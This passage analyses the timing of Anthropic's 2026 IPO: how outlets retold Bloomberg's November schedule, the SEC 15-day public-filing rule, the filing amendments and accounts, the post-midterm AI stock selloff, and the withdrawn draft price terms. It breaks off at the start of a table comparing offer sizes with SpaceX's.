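The next day, in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) repeated to financial advisers that the listing would probably come after the midterms. Despite the word "filing" in the title, Anthropic had not yet filed publicly, so the 15-day wait had not begun and nobody could calculate a date from September 28.

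### How other outlets retold Bloomberg's report

Bloomberg's report was the only one that week with new information about the schedule. It narrowed "after the midterms" to a particular week and added a goal and a latest date. Other outlets then repeated the plan with small changes, some of which altered its meaning.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*, covered the story for SiliconANGLE the same evening and described the plan as more definite. Wheatley wrote that Anthropic had "set a new target date of Nov. 9" and was determined to list by year-end "no matter what", but also that the discussions could still change the timeline, which is hard to reconcile with a set date.

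Two other retellings are more cautious. *Anthropic Eyes November IPO, Could Begin Marketing As Early As Nov 9* (2026), from India's Free Press Journal, says the company "could" begin marketing that week and had yet to finalize its timeline. *美股IPO丨Anthropic瞄準感恩節前完成IPO* (2026), from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), describes the year-end listing as an expectation. Since these two agree, they are probably closer to what Bloomberg's sources said. No company can promise to go public "no matter what", because the sale depends on investors' orders.

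On October 2 the German financial news agency dpa-AFX reported that Anthropic wanted to approach investors formally from November 9 and list in 2026. dpa-AFX's *IPO/Kreise* (2026) attributes the plan to insiders, but they are most likely Bloomberg's sources, since Bloomberg had published the same dates the day before. The report is therefore probably not independent confirmation. "From November 9" is narrower than "as soon as the week of November 9", since it points to the Monday.

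Many articles reported the plan in early October, but they probably all relied on the same group of anonymous sources. The mid-September reports support a date after the elections but don't mention the second week of November.

### Sooner or later than expected?

Free Press Journal wrote that the plan could bring Anthropic to the stock market "sooner than previously expected", but the Hong Kong Economic Journal correctly wrote that Anthropic had already postponed its listing.

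Every earlier target with a date fell before mid-November, from October, which Bloomberg Law reported in March, to the last days before the midterms, which Reuters reported on September 4. A debut in the week of November 16 was about three weeks later than the Reuters target but on time by the September 18 reports of a move to November.

The phrase makes sense only if readers had been expecting a listing at the very end of the year, which would make mid-November seem early. No report had named December as the target, though someone who had heard "after the midterms" and "by year-end" might have guessed it. Free Press Journal also reports that Anthropic had earlier planned to file publicly after the summer, and by October 2 it still had not done so.

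### Why Thanksgiving served as a limit

Companies customarily avoid going public in Thanksgiving week or the week after, though no rule prevents it. The Hong Kong Economic Journal gives the usual reason, which is that trading tends to stall in the days around the holiday.

US stock exchanges close on Thanksgiving Day and shut at 1 p.m. the next day, so Nasdaq would be open for three and a half hours between the close on Wednesday, November 25, and the opening on Monday, November 30. Many fund managers take that Friday off, and some are away all week.

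An IPO would suffer if fund managers were away before pricing, when the underwriters need them to study the prospectus, attend presentations and place orders. In October people still expected Anthropic to raise about as much as SpaceX had, at least $75 billion. An ordinary IPO can do without a few large institutions, but a sale of that size needs orders from most of them.

After an IPO is priced, active trading helps establish the stock's market price. Some institutions receive fewer shares than they asked for and buy more in the market, while others sell quickly for a profit. When few people are trading around Thanksgiving, each large order moves the price further. If bad news came on the holiday, new shareholders also couldn't sell on the exchange until Friday morning, when it opens for a shortened session.

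The underwriters have their own reason to want several normal trading days. If the price falls, they can more easily judge how many shares to buy back when many investors are trading.

Custom doesn't fix how many days a company should leave between its debut and Thanksgiving. A company with strong demand for its shares could accept a debut two days before the holiday when one with weaker demand would wait.

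### Fitting the steps into thirteen days

Stock exchanges are open on all 13 weekdays from Monday, November 9, to Wednesday, November 25. The SEC closes on one of them, Veterans Day (November 11), so it can't declare a registration statement effective that day, but the closure does not interrupt a roadshow.

Under SEC Rule 15c6-1, an offering priced after 4:30 p.m. New York time normally has two business days to settle, so it closes one business day after the first trade. To close by November 25, Anthropic had to set the price by Monday, November 23. That left at most 11 weekdays for the roadshow, including pricing day.

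Underwriters also tend to avoid pricing on a Friday, because investors would have to wait through a weekend of news before trading. November 20 was therefore an unlikely pricing date.

The table shows several schedules that would have met the goal, followed by the actual one. Roadshow days include the first day and pricing day.

| Schedule | Roadshow | Weekdays of marketing | First trade | Closing | Trading days before Thanksgiving |
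| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start on the Monday, nearly two weeks of marketing | November 9–19 | 9 | November 20 | November 23 | 4 |
| Start on the Friday, short roadshow | November 13–23 | 7 | November 24 | November 25 | 2 |
| Start a week late, short roadshow | November 16–24 | 7 | November 25 | November 27 | 1 |
| Actual dates | November 10–18 | 7 | November 19 | November 20 | 5 |

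The first schedule also fits the two-week rule of thumb in *What's the Deal?*. The third would have met the goal only technically, because the shares would have traded for one day before the holiday and buyers would have paid for them on the Friday after it, a shortened trading day.

The week of November 9 was the earliest roadshow start that the sources mentioned, but any later start would have made the schedule tight. Anthropic could have absorbed a delay of three or four days by shortening the roadshow and still listed before Thanksgiving. A delay of more than a week would have pushed the listing into December.

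Starting earlier would have left more time, but the elections were on November 3, and the company needed third-quarter accounts for a mid-November sale. There were only 16 trading days between the vote and Thanksgiving. If Anthropic wanted to avoid both, the second week of November was the obvious time to begin.

Anthropic did not use all the time available. Its launch notice (Anthropic, 2026) gave Tuesday, November 10, as the start of the roadshow. Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that the IPO was priced on Wednesday, November 18. The offering closed on November 20, leaving three trading days before Thanksgiving.

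### The year-end fallback

If Anthropic missed Thanksgiving, it would have had about three weeks left to go public in 2026, because IPOs usually stop around the middle of December and resume in the second or third week of January. December was still a realistic alternative, since large companies have listed close to that stop. DoorDash and Airbnb went public on December 9 and 10, 2020, and the medical supplier Medline on December 17, 2025.

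| Week in 2026 | Use for Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| November 30 – December 4 | Good for starting a roadshow |
| December 7–11 | Good for pricing, except that the Federal Reserve was due to announce its decision on interest rates on December 9 |
| December 14–18 | The last practical week for pricing |
| December 21–24 | Effectively closed, with a shortened session on Christmas Eve |
| December 28–31 | Effectively closed |

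A seven-day roadshow starting on Monday, November 30, would have led to pricing on December 8 and a first trade on December 9. The Federal Reserve announces its decision that afternoon, a few hours after a new stock would normally start trading. Anthropic could have avoided the overlap by marketing the shares for two more days. A roadshow starting on December 7 would have led to pricing on December 15, and one starting much later would have run into Christmas week.

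The company could also have begun marketing before Thanksgiving and priced the shares after it. The slowest days of the season would then have fallen in the middle of the roadshow, and investors would have had to keep their orders open over a long weekend. Underwriters prefer a short period between orders and pricing because the market has less time to move.

"By year-end" therefore meant roughly "by December 18", and the roadshow had to start about a week and a half before that. Under the fallback, the roadshow could start about four weeks later than November 9.

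#### What a slip into 2027 would have required

The rules on stale accounts would have allowed a January IPO, because the September accounts could be used until February 16, 2027. The auditors' comfort letter set a slightly earlier limit of February 11.

If IPO activity resumed on January 11, a seven-day roadshow would have ended on January 20, allowing for the holiday on January 18. This would have left about three weeks for any further delay before mid-February, after which the company would have needed audited accounts for 2026. Large companies typically finish those in late February or March, so missing the January window could have pushed the IPO into the spring.

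Investors in January would also have asked about the fourth quarter, which would have just ended. Anthropic would probably have had to give them at least an estimate, and a slower quarter could have lowered demand, the same risk as in the fall.

A delay into 2027 would also have brought the IPO closer to OpenAI's. Reuters noted on September 28 that, according to media reports, OpenAI would list by early 2027. Anthropic would very likely be first if it listed by year-end. In January or February, it might have had to compete with OpenAI for investors in the same weeks.

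Anthropic's need for money was a weaker reason to hurry. The draft prospectus showed $518 billion in obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure. Reuters wrote that Anthropic planned to spend this in the coming year, while Wheatley and the Hong Kong Economic Journal wrote "years". "Years" is far more plausible, since the company's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion. An IPO as large as SpaceX's would have covered about a seventh of the $518 billion. But Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May, and a two-month delay would hardly have left it short of money.

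The state of the market was a better argument for going early. Reuters reported that AI and chip stocks had recently sold off. SpaceX shares, sold at $135 in the company's June IPO, had reached $160 on the first day but were now trading at about $147. Investors in the IPO still had a profit, but anyone who had bought at $160 had lost about 8%. Going early made sense if Anthropic expected the market to worsen, but waiting would have been better if the market recovered. None of the sources reported which the company expected.

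### The investor meeting of October 14

On the day news of the November plan came out, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would hold an investor day before the IPO. According to Free Press Journal, the company was preparing to meet prospective investors at its San Francisco headquarters on October 14. Some were considering a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

The meeting came before the public filing, so the same restrictions applied as in July and August, but the content seems to have been different. Participants in the August meetings had not discussed specific financial figures. On October 14 Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion and that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The date matches the planned meeting, so investors almost certainly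 heard the figures there.

An adjusted profit leaves out costs that a company considers unrepresentative, often employee stock compensation and certain accounting charges. Leaving them out can change the result substantially. Of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025, roughly $34 billion came from a rise in the estimated value of financing that could convert into shares, not from operating spending. Investors would need the full accounts to see what the adjustments removed.

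The third-quarter growth rate in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $4.8 billion. Revenue therefore grew by about $6.8 billion (140%) in the second quarter and $5.2 billion (45%) in the third. Growth slowed in both dollars and percent, which supports The Information's doubts about the timing of the sale, though it was still very fast for a company of that size.

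#### What the meeting did for the schedule

October 14 was only two weeks after the quarter ended, too early for finished accounts. By giving a revenue figure then, Anthropic let large investors start updating their forecasts almost four weeks before the roadshow. The banks could also learn what these investors thought the shares were worth before having to publish a price range.

This probably helps explain why the later roadshow could be so short. A fund manager who has already met the executives and asked the difficult questions needs less time to decide on an order. The July and August meetings began this process, and the investor day continued it with actual results.

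The meeting also risked delaying the IPO. Wheatley's article made the figures public that evening, before Anthropic was allowed to market its shares to individuals. Similar publicity led Salesforce, a software company, to postpone its IPO in 2004, after a newspaper profile of its chief executive raised questions at the SEC. Anthropic seems to have avoided such a delay, and it filed publicly 12 days after the meeting.

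### The plan through the rest of October

Reports after the meeting left the schedule unchanged. On October 15, Dina described the figures as coming ahead of a November IPO but cited no new source for the November date. This shows the plan was still current but does not separately confirm it.

Anthropic's own actions are better evidence. It shared an early revenue figure in mid-October, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected to wait until December, because the complete accounts would have been ready well before its roadshow. The public filing, which *Anthropic set to make stock market debut* (Eadicicco, Duffy and Towfighi, 2026) covered on October 26, was stronger evidence still, because it let competitors see the company's finances and started the 15-day wait.

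On November 6, Anthropic still planned to start the roadshow the following week, although the potential investors in Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) doubted that it could. The only part of the October plan that had become impossible by then was starting on Monday, November 9. Anthropic had filed on October 26, so under the 15-day rule the roadshow could start no earlier than Tuesday, November 10.

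## The public filing of October 26 and the 15-day rule

Anthropic published its registration statement on Monday, October 26, 2026, and opened its roadshow on Tuesday, November 10, the first day the 15-day rule allowed.

### A condition of confidential review

The 15-day rule applies only to companies that ask the SEC to review a draft in private. It is probably meant to give the public time to read the documents before the company begins to market its shares.

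Congress wrote the rule for small companies in the JOBS Act of April 5, 2012, which added Section 6(e) to the Securities Act and let emerging growth companies submit draft registration statements confidentially. In return, they had to publish those drafts at least 21 days before the roadshow, according to Posner's *SEC Posts FAQs re Confidential Submission of Registration Statements*. The FAST Act cut the period to 15 days in December 2015. Under the 21-day rule, Anthropic's October 26 filing would have allowed a roadshow from November 16, and seven weekdays of marketing would have ended two days before Thanksgiving.

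Section 6(e) does not cover Anthropic, which left the box for emerging growth companies unchecked on the cover of its registration statement. The company came under the rule through the cover letter required by the SEC staff's 2017 policy, which takes the 15 days from the statute. If there is no roadshow, the company counts the 15 days back from the date it wants the registration statement to take effect.

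The 15-day rule was, strictly speaking, a promise Anthropic made to the SEC's staff. The staff write that their answers about the policy "are not rules, regulations or statements of the Commission". But a company has a strong reason to keep the promise, because it needs the same staff to declare its registration statement effective a few weeks later.

The 15-day period does not appear to have changed in 2026. The SEC's staff kept it when they loosened other parts of the policy in March 2025, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The SEC's proposals of May 2026 were still open for comment until July 27, according to Dunshee (2026), writing on a blog of the law firm Cooley. They would make most of the special provisions for emerging growth companies unnecessary, but another law firm, A&O Shearman, lists confidential submission as an exception. Anthropic's dates also match the 15-day period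 exactly.

### How to count the days

The 15 days are calendar days. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs contrasts them with the two-business-day wait that SEC staff set for a company's later offerings. The day of filing does not count, so for Anthropic October 27 was the first day and November 10 the fifteenth, with two weekends in between.

Weekends still affect the filing date, because EDGAR accepts filings only on business days. A registration statement that arrives after 5:30 p.m. New York time normally gets the next business day's date. Fifteen days before a Monday is always a Sunday, so a company that wants to open its roadshow on a Monday has to file by the preceding Friday, 17 days ahead. A company that files on a Monday can start on the Tuesday 15 days later, as Anthropic did.

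If the deadline for stale accounts falls on a weekend, it moves to the next business day. That extension does not help here, because filing on the Monday instead of the Sunday would leave only 14 days before the roadshow, and the staff ask for at least 15.

#### Did the October 14 meeting count as a roadshow?

The SEC defines a roadshow as an offer in which managers give a presentation about the offering and discuss the company, its management or the securities. Anthropic's investor meeting on October 14, 12 days before the filing, could fit that definition. If it had counted as a roadshow, Anthropic would have had to publish its registration statement by September 29.

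The SEC staff's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) addresses this conflict, saying that the staff would not object if an emerging growth company did not treat its testing-the-waters meetings as a roadshow. That answer predates Rule 163B, the exemption open to a company of Anthropic's size, but the same reasoning should still apply. Otherwise, a large company that used confidential review could hardly hold such meetings before its public filing.

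The staff's answer protects only meetings limited to institutional investors. A company that markets its shares at an event also open to wealthy individuals must publish its registration statement 15 days before the event.

### The reported plans, worked backward

Because of the rule, anyone could use EDGAR to check a reported schedule. If the company had not filed publicly at least 15 days before the planned roadshow, the roadshow could not start on time.

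| Plan, by date of report | Roadshow start | 15 days earlier | Last day to file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 20: public filing at the end of August | Tuesday, September 15 | Monday, August 31 | August 31 |
| August 27: public filing after Labor Day | Wednesday, September 23 | Tuesday, September 8 | September 8 |
| September 4: marketing from mid-October | Monday, October 12 | Sunday, September 27 | Friday, September 25 |
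| The same plan, starting later that week | Thursday, October 15 | Wednesday, September 30 | September 30 |
| October 1: week of November 9, earliest start | Monday, November 9 | Sunday, October 25 | Friday, October 23 |
| The same plan, latest start | Friday, November 13 | Thursday, October 29 | October 29 |
| Year-end fallback, starting after Thanksgiving | Monday, November 30 | Sunday, November 15 | Friday, November 13 |
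| Actual dates | Tuesday, November 10 | Monday, October 26 | October 26 |

The reports gave filing dates for the first two plans, and the table's roadshow dates for those plans are the earliest the 15-day rule would have allowed. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gave the same roadshow date for the second plan and noted that prediction markets pointed to pricing in October.

Under the September 4 plan, the prospectus was due in late September and marketing was to start in mid-October, only about 15 days later. Reuters' sources probably worked out one date from the other.

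A listing just before the elections would have allowed slightly more time. A seven-weekday roadshow could have started as late as October 21, with pricing on October 29 and the first trade on Friday, October 30. That schedule required Anthropic to file publicly by Tuesday, October 6. It did not do so, which was enough to rule out a pre-election listing unless the roadshow was even shorter. The press had already reported the move to November by then, so the missing filing mainly confirmed it.

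Under the same rule, the October 1 plan for a roadshow starting on Monday, November 9, required a filing by Sunday, October 25, which in practice meant Friday, October 23. After that Friday, dpa-AFX's version of the plan, with a start on November 9, was impossible. Bloomberg's version, "as soon as the week of November 9", was still possible if Anthropic filed by Thursday, October 29.

No source explains why Anthropic filed on the Monday and not on the Friday before. By waiting over the weekend, it lost one day of marketing, which it turned out not to need. Anthropic could have filed as late as Friday, October 30, and still met its Thanksgiving goal, because a seven-weekday roadshow starting on November 16 would have allowed the shares to trade on the day before the holiday.

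### What Anthropic published on October 26

In its notice that day, Anthropic (2026) named the exchange and ticker symbol and directed readers to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley for copies of the prospectus. Rule 135 had barred it from naming its underwriters in June, but the less restrictive Rule 134 allows a company to name them once it has publicly filed a suitable registration statement.

The 15-day rule also covers every confidential draft, from the first on June 1 to the last revision. The drafts can stay unsigned, and the auditors do not have to consent to them retroactively. Readers can compare the drafts to see what the company changed, but they won't know what the SEC's staff asked until the SEC publishes its comment letters.

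The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) described the filing as the start of the countdown to a November listing. Investors expected the company to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August. The prospectus did not include a price range or a number of shares, so nobody could check that estimate against it.

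#### Why the first version had June accounts

The October 26 version contained accounts up to June 30, although the third quarter had ended almost four weeks earlier and the company would need the newer figures before it could sell any shares. The 15-day wait is probably why it published accounts that would be out of date within days.

Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 with its June accounts, so the 15 days ran while its accountants finished the third quarter. It added the third-quarter accounts on November 2. If it had waited until then to file publicly, the roadshow could have started no earlier than November 17, a week later than the October filing allowed. Seven weekdays of marketing would have ended on November 25, and the first trade would have fallen on the shortened Friday after Thanksgiving.

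Anthropic also could not have omitted the half-year accounts from the October filing and added them later. An emerging growth company may omit accounts that it reasonably expects to replace before the offering, provided it adds everything required before it distributes a preliminary prospectus. For larger companies, the SEC staff allow this only in a confidential draft. Their public filings must meet the rules in force on the filing date, and on October 26 those rules required the half-year accounts. These were 118 days old, still within the age limit.

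### The third-quarter accounts of November 2

Anthropic filed Amendment No. 1 a week after the first version and 33 days after the quarter ended. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), by the investment firm AdValorem, gives the main results, drawing on reports by CNBC and Reuters.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |

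Revenue therefore grew 47% from one quarter to the next. It was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Anthropic's IPO website.

The $16.8 billion estimate that investors heard on October 14 was only about 1% below the final figure, but they had less warning about costs. In mid-October, the company described itself as profitable on an adjusted basis. The accounts showed an operating loss, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion spent on computing power under short-term commitments. Both statements can be true, but an investor who knew only the mid-October figures would have thought the company was doing better than the accounts showed.

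Nolan (2026) put both pieces of bad news in the headline, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The slowdown was already known, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had listed it among ten main points on October 28, five days before the amendment. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The main new information was the operating loss. Advisers had presented the newer accounts as an advantage of the November date, but the accounts also gave investors who worried about profits a new reason for concern.

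The amendment also updated the company's commitments to pay for computing power and infrastructure. The total was $518 billion in the confidential version that Reuters saw in September. Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion in the October 26 version, and by November 2 it had reached $895.4 billion. The three figures may not cover the same contracts. According to AdValorem, about $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was due within 12 months of September 30, and Anthropic expected to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030.

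Anthropic filed its third-quarter accounts in a public amendment eight days before the roadshow, but this did not restart the 15-day wait. The rule covers the first public version and the confidential drafts, and a company can keep amending the public version afterwards. But if a company returns to confidential submissions after filing publicly, it must publish the new drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow. If Anthropic had sent the accounts to the SEC confidentially and published them on November 2, it would have had to delay the roadshow by a week.

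### The blanks and when a company must fill them

The cover of the October 26 version left the share count and price range blank, and its registration number was incomplete because the SEC assigns the number on filing. The cover of Amendment No. 1 had the number but still no share count or price range. Anthropic added those on the first day of the roadshow in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later, on the day before pricing, it filed a fourth public version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

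| Item | October 26 | November 2 | November 10 | November 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest accounts | June 30 | September 30 | September 30 | September 30 |
| Number of shares | Blank | Blank | Filled in | Unchanged |
| Price range | Blank | Blank | Filled in | Unchanged |
| Date of the preliminary prospectus | Blank | Blank | November 10 | November 17 |
| Nasdaq listing | Applied for | Applied for | Applied for | Approved |
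| Final price, underwriting discount and proceeds | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| First page of the risk factors | 26 | 27 | 29 | 30 |

The last row roughly measures how much text the company added before the risk factors, about four pages in three weeks. The cover changed in small ways too. In October, Anthropic planned to authorize a special class of stock for employees "upon the completion" of the offering. From November 2, it planned to do so immediately before completion.

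A company can leave the price blank in its public filing because the SEC's staff do not need it to review the disclosure, and the price depends on the market in the week of the sale. If Anthropic had included a price range on October 26, it would have had to guess what investors would pay in mid-November, before they had seen the third-quarter accounts. If the range had proved too high, Anthropic would have had to cut the price publicly.

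A company must pay the SEC's registration fee even if it leaves blanks in the filing because it hasn't decided how many shares to sell. It can calculate the fee from an estimated dollar amount and pay more if it raises the estimate.

#### Before the roadshow

A company going public must fill in the price range and the number of shares before it circulates a preliminary prospectus to investors. The SEC's prospectus rules require the range to be a genuine estimate. Fund managers could hardly place useful orders without knowing roughly what the company is worth at the offering price and how large the sale will be.

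The rules also require current accounts at this stage. On November 10 Anthropic could still have used the June figures, which were then 133 days old, but they would have expired two days later, in the first week of marketing. Anthropic would then have had to add the new quarter's figures and make sure that every investor who had read the old prospectus learned of the operating loss. Because the new quarter's accounts were in place on November 2, it could use a single prospectus for the whole roadshow.

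#### Before effectiveness

The registration statement must be complete by the time the SEC declares it effective, except for the price and the figures that depend on it, such as the underwriting discount and the proceeds. Rule 430A allows a company to leave these out and supply them in the final prospectus. Without this rule, the company would have to agree on a price, file another amendment and wait for the SEC's order before it could confirm any sales.

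That is why the price table in the November 17 version was still empty one day before the sale. The only substantive change on the cover was a statement that Nasdaq had approved the listing.

Anthropic filled in the last blank, the price, on the evening of November 18. It sold more shares than the November 17 cover indicated.

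## Doubts about the date and the withdrawn draft terms, November 3 to 9

The US midterm elections took place on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, one week before the earliest date the 15-day rule allowed Anthropic to start its roadshow. In September, people familiar with the IPO had told Reuters they did not expect the vote to affect the offering much. On Thursday, November 5, AI stocks fell so sharply that some potential investors doubted whether Anthropic could still list in November.

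### The elections and the fall in AI stocks

Democrats won the House and the Senate. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow the building of data centers, according to Gioino (2026) in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

Most stocks rose at first. On Wednesday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, made its biggest gain after a midterm election in 44 years, and the price of oil fell more than 8%. But shares of companies that depend directly on data centers fell that day. Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, lost 13%, and the power company Vistra lost 14%.

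The rest of the technology sector followed on Thursday. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and closed 11.9% below its October high, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The broader S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was heading for a two-day loss of 18% that afternoon, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

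| | Wednesday, November 4 | Thursday, November 5 | Both days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dow Jones | +3.0% | −3.4% | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |
| Nvidia | −3% | −9.3% | −12% |
| CoreWeave | About −10% | −9.8% | About −19% |

The Dow hardly moved over the two days, so the fall was mainly in AI stocks. Nam (2026), in *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout*, put the loss at $2 trillion for technology stocks, while Gioino, writing before trading had ended, put it at roughly $3 trillion for all US stocks. The closing percentages are more reliable than these dollar estimates.

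Investors feared that Congress and the states would restrict data centers. If governments paused construction, technology companies would buy fewer chips and less electricity. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the US would now be canceled. He also expected growth in the industry's investment to peak in 2027, not in 2028 or 2029.

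The elections probably set off the fall but do not fully explain it. Investors knew the main results on Wednesday, when Nvidia lost only 3%. Asian stock markets then fell overnight, and the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm fell about 11% on Thursday after weak earnings. AP also noted that AI stocks had been swinging for months because borrowing had become expensive, and that critics had long considered them overpriced.

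Slower construction would eventually hurt Anthropic, mostly by limiting the computing power it could buy. The effect on its share price was more immediate, because investors compare a new stock with similar ones they can already buy, and many of those had just become much cheaper.

The two postponements in September turned out to help buyers. Under the September 4 plan, anyone who bought shares in the IPO would have faced this drop in the second week of trading. Because the IPO was moved to November, investors could take the drop into account before ordering shares.

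### The Reuters report of November 5

On Thursday evening, Reuters reported that potential investors doubted whether Anthropic could start its roadshow the next week and list in November, citing four people familiar with investor discussions. The sources said investors wanted a lower valuation before committing, and that some saw the recently discussed $1.5 trillion as the high end. Anthropic declined to comment on the doubts.

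The four people described what investors thought, not what the company had decided. The investors were also negotiating, and buyers who want a discount have a reason to signal to the seller, including through the press, that the deal is in trouble. The article is therefore good evidence that investors wanted to pay less, but weak evidence that Anthropic was considering a delay.

Sources said that Anthropic might postpone the IPO until the market was steadier if AI-related assets remained under pressure, according to 格隆汇's *消息人士：若AI资产持续承压，Anthropic或推迟上市* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. On November 5, nobody could know whether that condition would be met.

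#### How much lower?

Some prospective backers favored a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*. 劉 (2026), in *Anthropic IPO驚傳變數！693億美元募資緊急撤回 估值傳下修至1.3兆美元*, cites a Bloomberg report that investors were discussing $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, compared with as much as $2 trillion in early October. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was still discussing the price with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

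The two sides may have been closer than these figures suggest, because it is unclear which share count each was using. An investor asking for $1 trillion based on outstanding shares and a banker proposing $1.4 trillion based on fully diluted shares could have meant the same price per share.

#### The missing October revenue

Two of the four people told Reuters that investors were eagerly awaiting Anthropic's October revenue, which the company had left blank in its November 2 amendment. Growth had slowed in the third quarter, and the October figure would help investors judge whether it was still slowing.

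Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *AI*, a newsletter post of November 11 (Parekh, 2026). If that figure is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, October revenue was about $6.75 billion, 19% more than the monthly average for the third quarter. That average is centered on August, so the increase covers roughly two months of growth and does not show whether growth had picked up again.

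### Waiting or going ahead

Investors made most of the arguments for waiting. Free Press Journal reported that some prospective backers suggested that Anthropic raise less money or delay the listing. The company had not yet finalized its valuation, the size of the offering or the timetable. Reuters said geopolitical uncertainty made the outlook for new offerings in general less certain. The war with Iran was still going on, and oil cost about $98 a barrel.

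Anthropic also had about four weeks to spare under the year-end fallback. If AI stocks recovered in the meantime, it could ask for a higher price.

The main argument for going ahead was the company's need for money. The people who spoke to Reuters cited that need as a reason Anthropic might have to offer a bigger discount. They pointed to its record of quarterly losses (though it had made an operating profit in the second quarter) and its large commitments to partners in the AI buildout. Needing cash weakens a seller's bargaining position, but also makes it harder to call off the sale.

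The $69.8 billion in commitments due by the end of September 2027 was slightly more than the $62.5 billion that Anthropic could expect from the IPO at the top of the published range. But after its May funding round, the company could probably have waited a few weeks, so it did not need to list in November for the money.

Reuters added its own argument for going ahead, writing that a delay would probably increase concern about the health of the AI industry, just after voters had backed limits on data centers. Anthropic had a direct reason to avoid that, because it relied on other companies to borrow and build on its behalf. Lenders might have charged those companies higher interest if the industry's best-known IPO was delayed.

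Investors would have noticed a delay within days if no roadshow began, even though Anthropic had never announced a date. The company had filed publicly on October 26, and the press had been reporting the week of November 9 as the expected date for over a month.

Anthropic could start the roadshow without committing to a sale, and doing so would show it what investors would pay, which it could not learn from anonymous remarks in the press. But canceling after publishing a price range would look worse than never having started. On balance, the case for going ahead was stronger, unless AI stocks kept falling at the same speed.

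### The terms sent to the banks on November 9

Late on Monday, November 9, Anthropic sent its banks an updated prospectus with the terms of the sale. 劉 reports that Reuters obtained a copy, which listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each. At the top of the range, the sale would have raised $69.3 billion.

Within hours, Anthropic told the bankers that the pricing information was inaccurate and that it would send revised details, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Information reported on Monday evening, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had asked for the document back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026) appeared at 10:30 p.m. New York time.

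For a few hours, nobody outside the deal knew whether the mistake was in the number of shares, the price range or the total. Anthropic published the actual terms on Tuesday in the amendment it filed with the SEC.

| | Withdrawn version | Filed version | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of shares | 866.7 million | 825 million | −4.8% |
| Lowest price | $70 | $70 | None |
| Highest price | $80 | $78 | −2.5% |
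| Amount raised at the lowest price | $60.7 billion | $57.8 billion | −4.8% |
| Amount raised at the highest price | $69.3 billion | $64.4 billion | −7.2% |
| Separate private placement | $26 billion | $26 billion | None |

At the top of the price range, the filed offer was $5 billion smaller than the one in the withdrawn draft. About two-thirds of the reduction came from selling fewer shares and the rest from the lower maximum price. Both versions included the same private placement, a direct sale of shares to seven technology companies at the IPO price.

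The episode did not delay the roadshow, which began on Tuesday. It also resolved the doubts investors had raised on Thursday about the date, since a company that sends its underwriters a share count and price range on a Monday evening is about to launch, even if it has to correct the numbers. The remaining question was the price.

### Why the numbers changed

The press reported the figures in the first version and Anthropic's message that they were inaccurate. The second version is on the SEC's public database. Parekh notes that Anthropic didn't say what was wrong, and no named person has explained why the two versions differ.

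Parekh, who used to work at Goldman Sachs, attributes the change to haggling with the market, which fits reports that Anthropic and its banks were still discussing the price. If he is right, investors gained very little that night. The top of the range fell by $2, a small cut after a week in which Nvidia lost 12% in two days. The bottom, which would have mattered most to investors who wanted a much lower valuation, stayed at $70.

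A mistake is at least as likely. Anthropic called the figures inaccurate, which would be an odd way to describe terms it had just decided to change. Two numbers differed, so a single typing error cannot be the cause, but someone may have sent a draft from before the last round of talks. In that case, the drafts could have differed because of haggling, but the banks saw the wrong one by mistake.

Parekh passes on, without endorsing, a theory that circulated on Wall Street that the original numbers looked set to beat SpaceX's record and something got lost in the communications. The arithmetic gives this little support. The table compares the amounts at the top of each range with SpaceX's, assuming the withdrawn version had the usual 15% over-allotment option.

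| | Withdrawn version | Filed version | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
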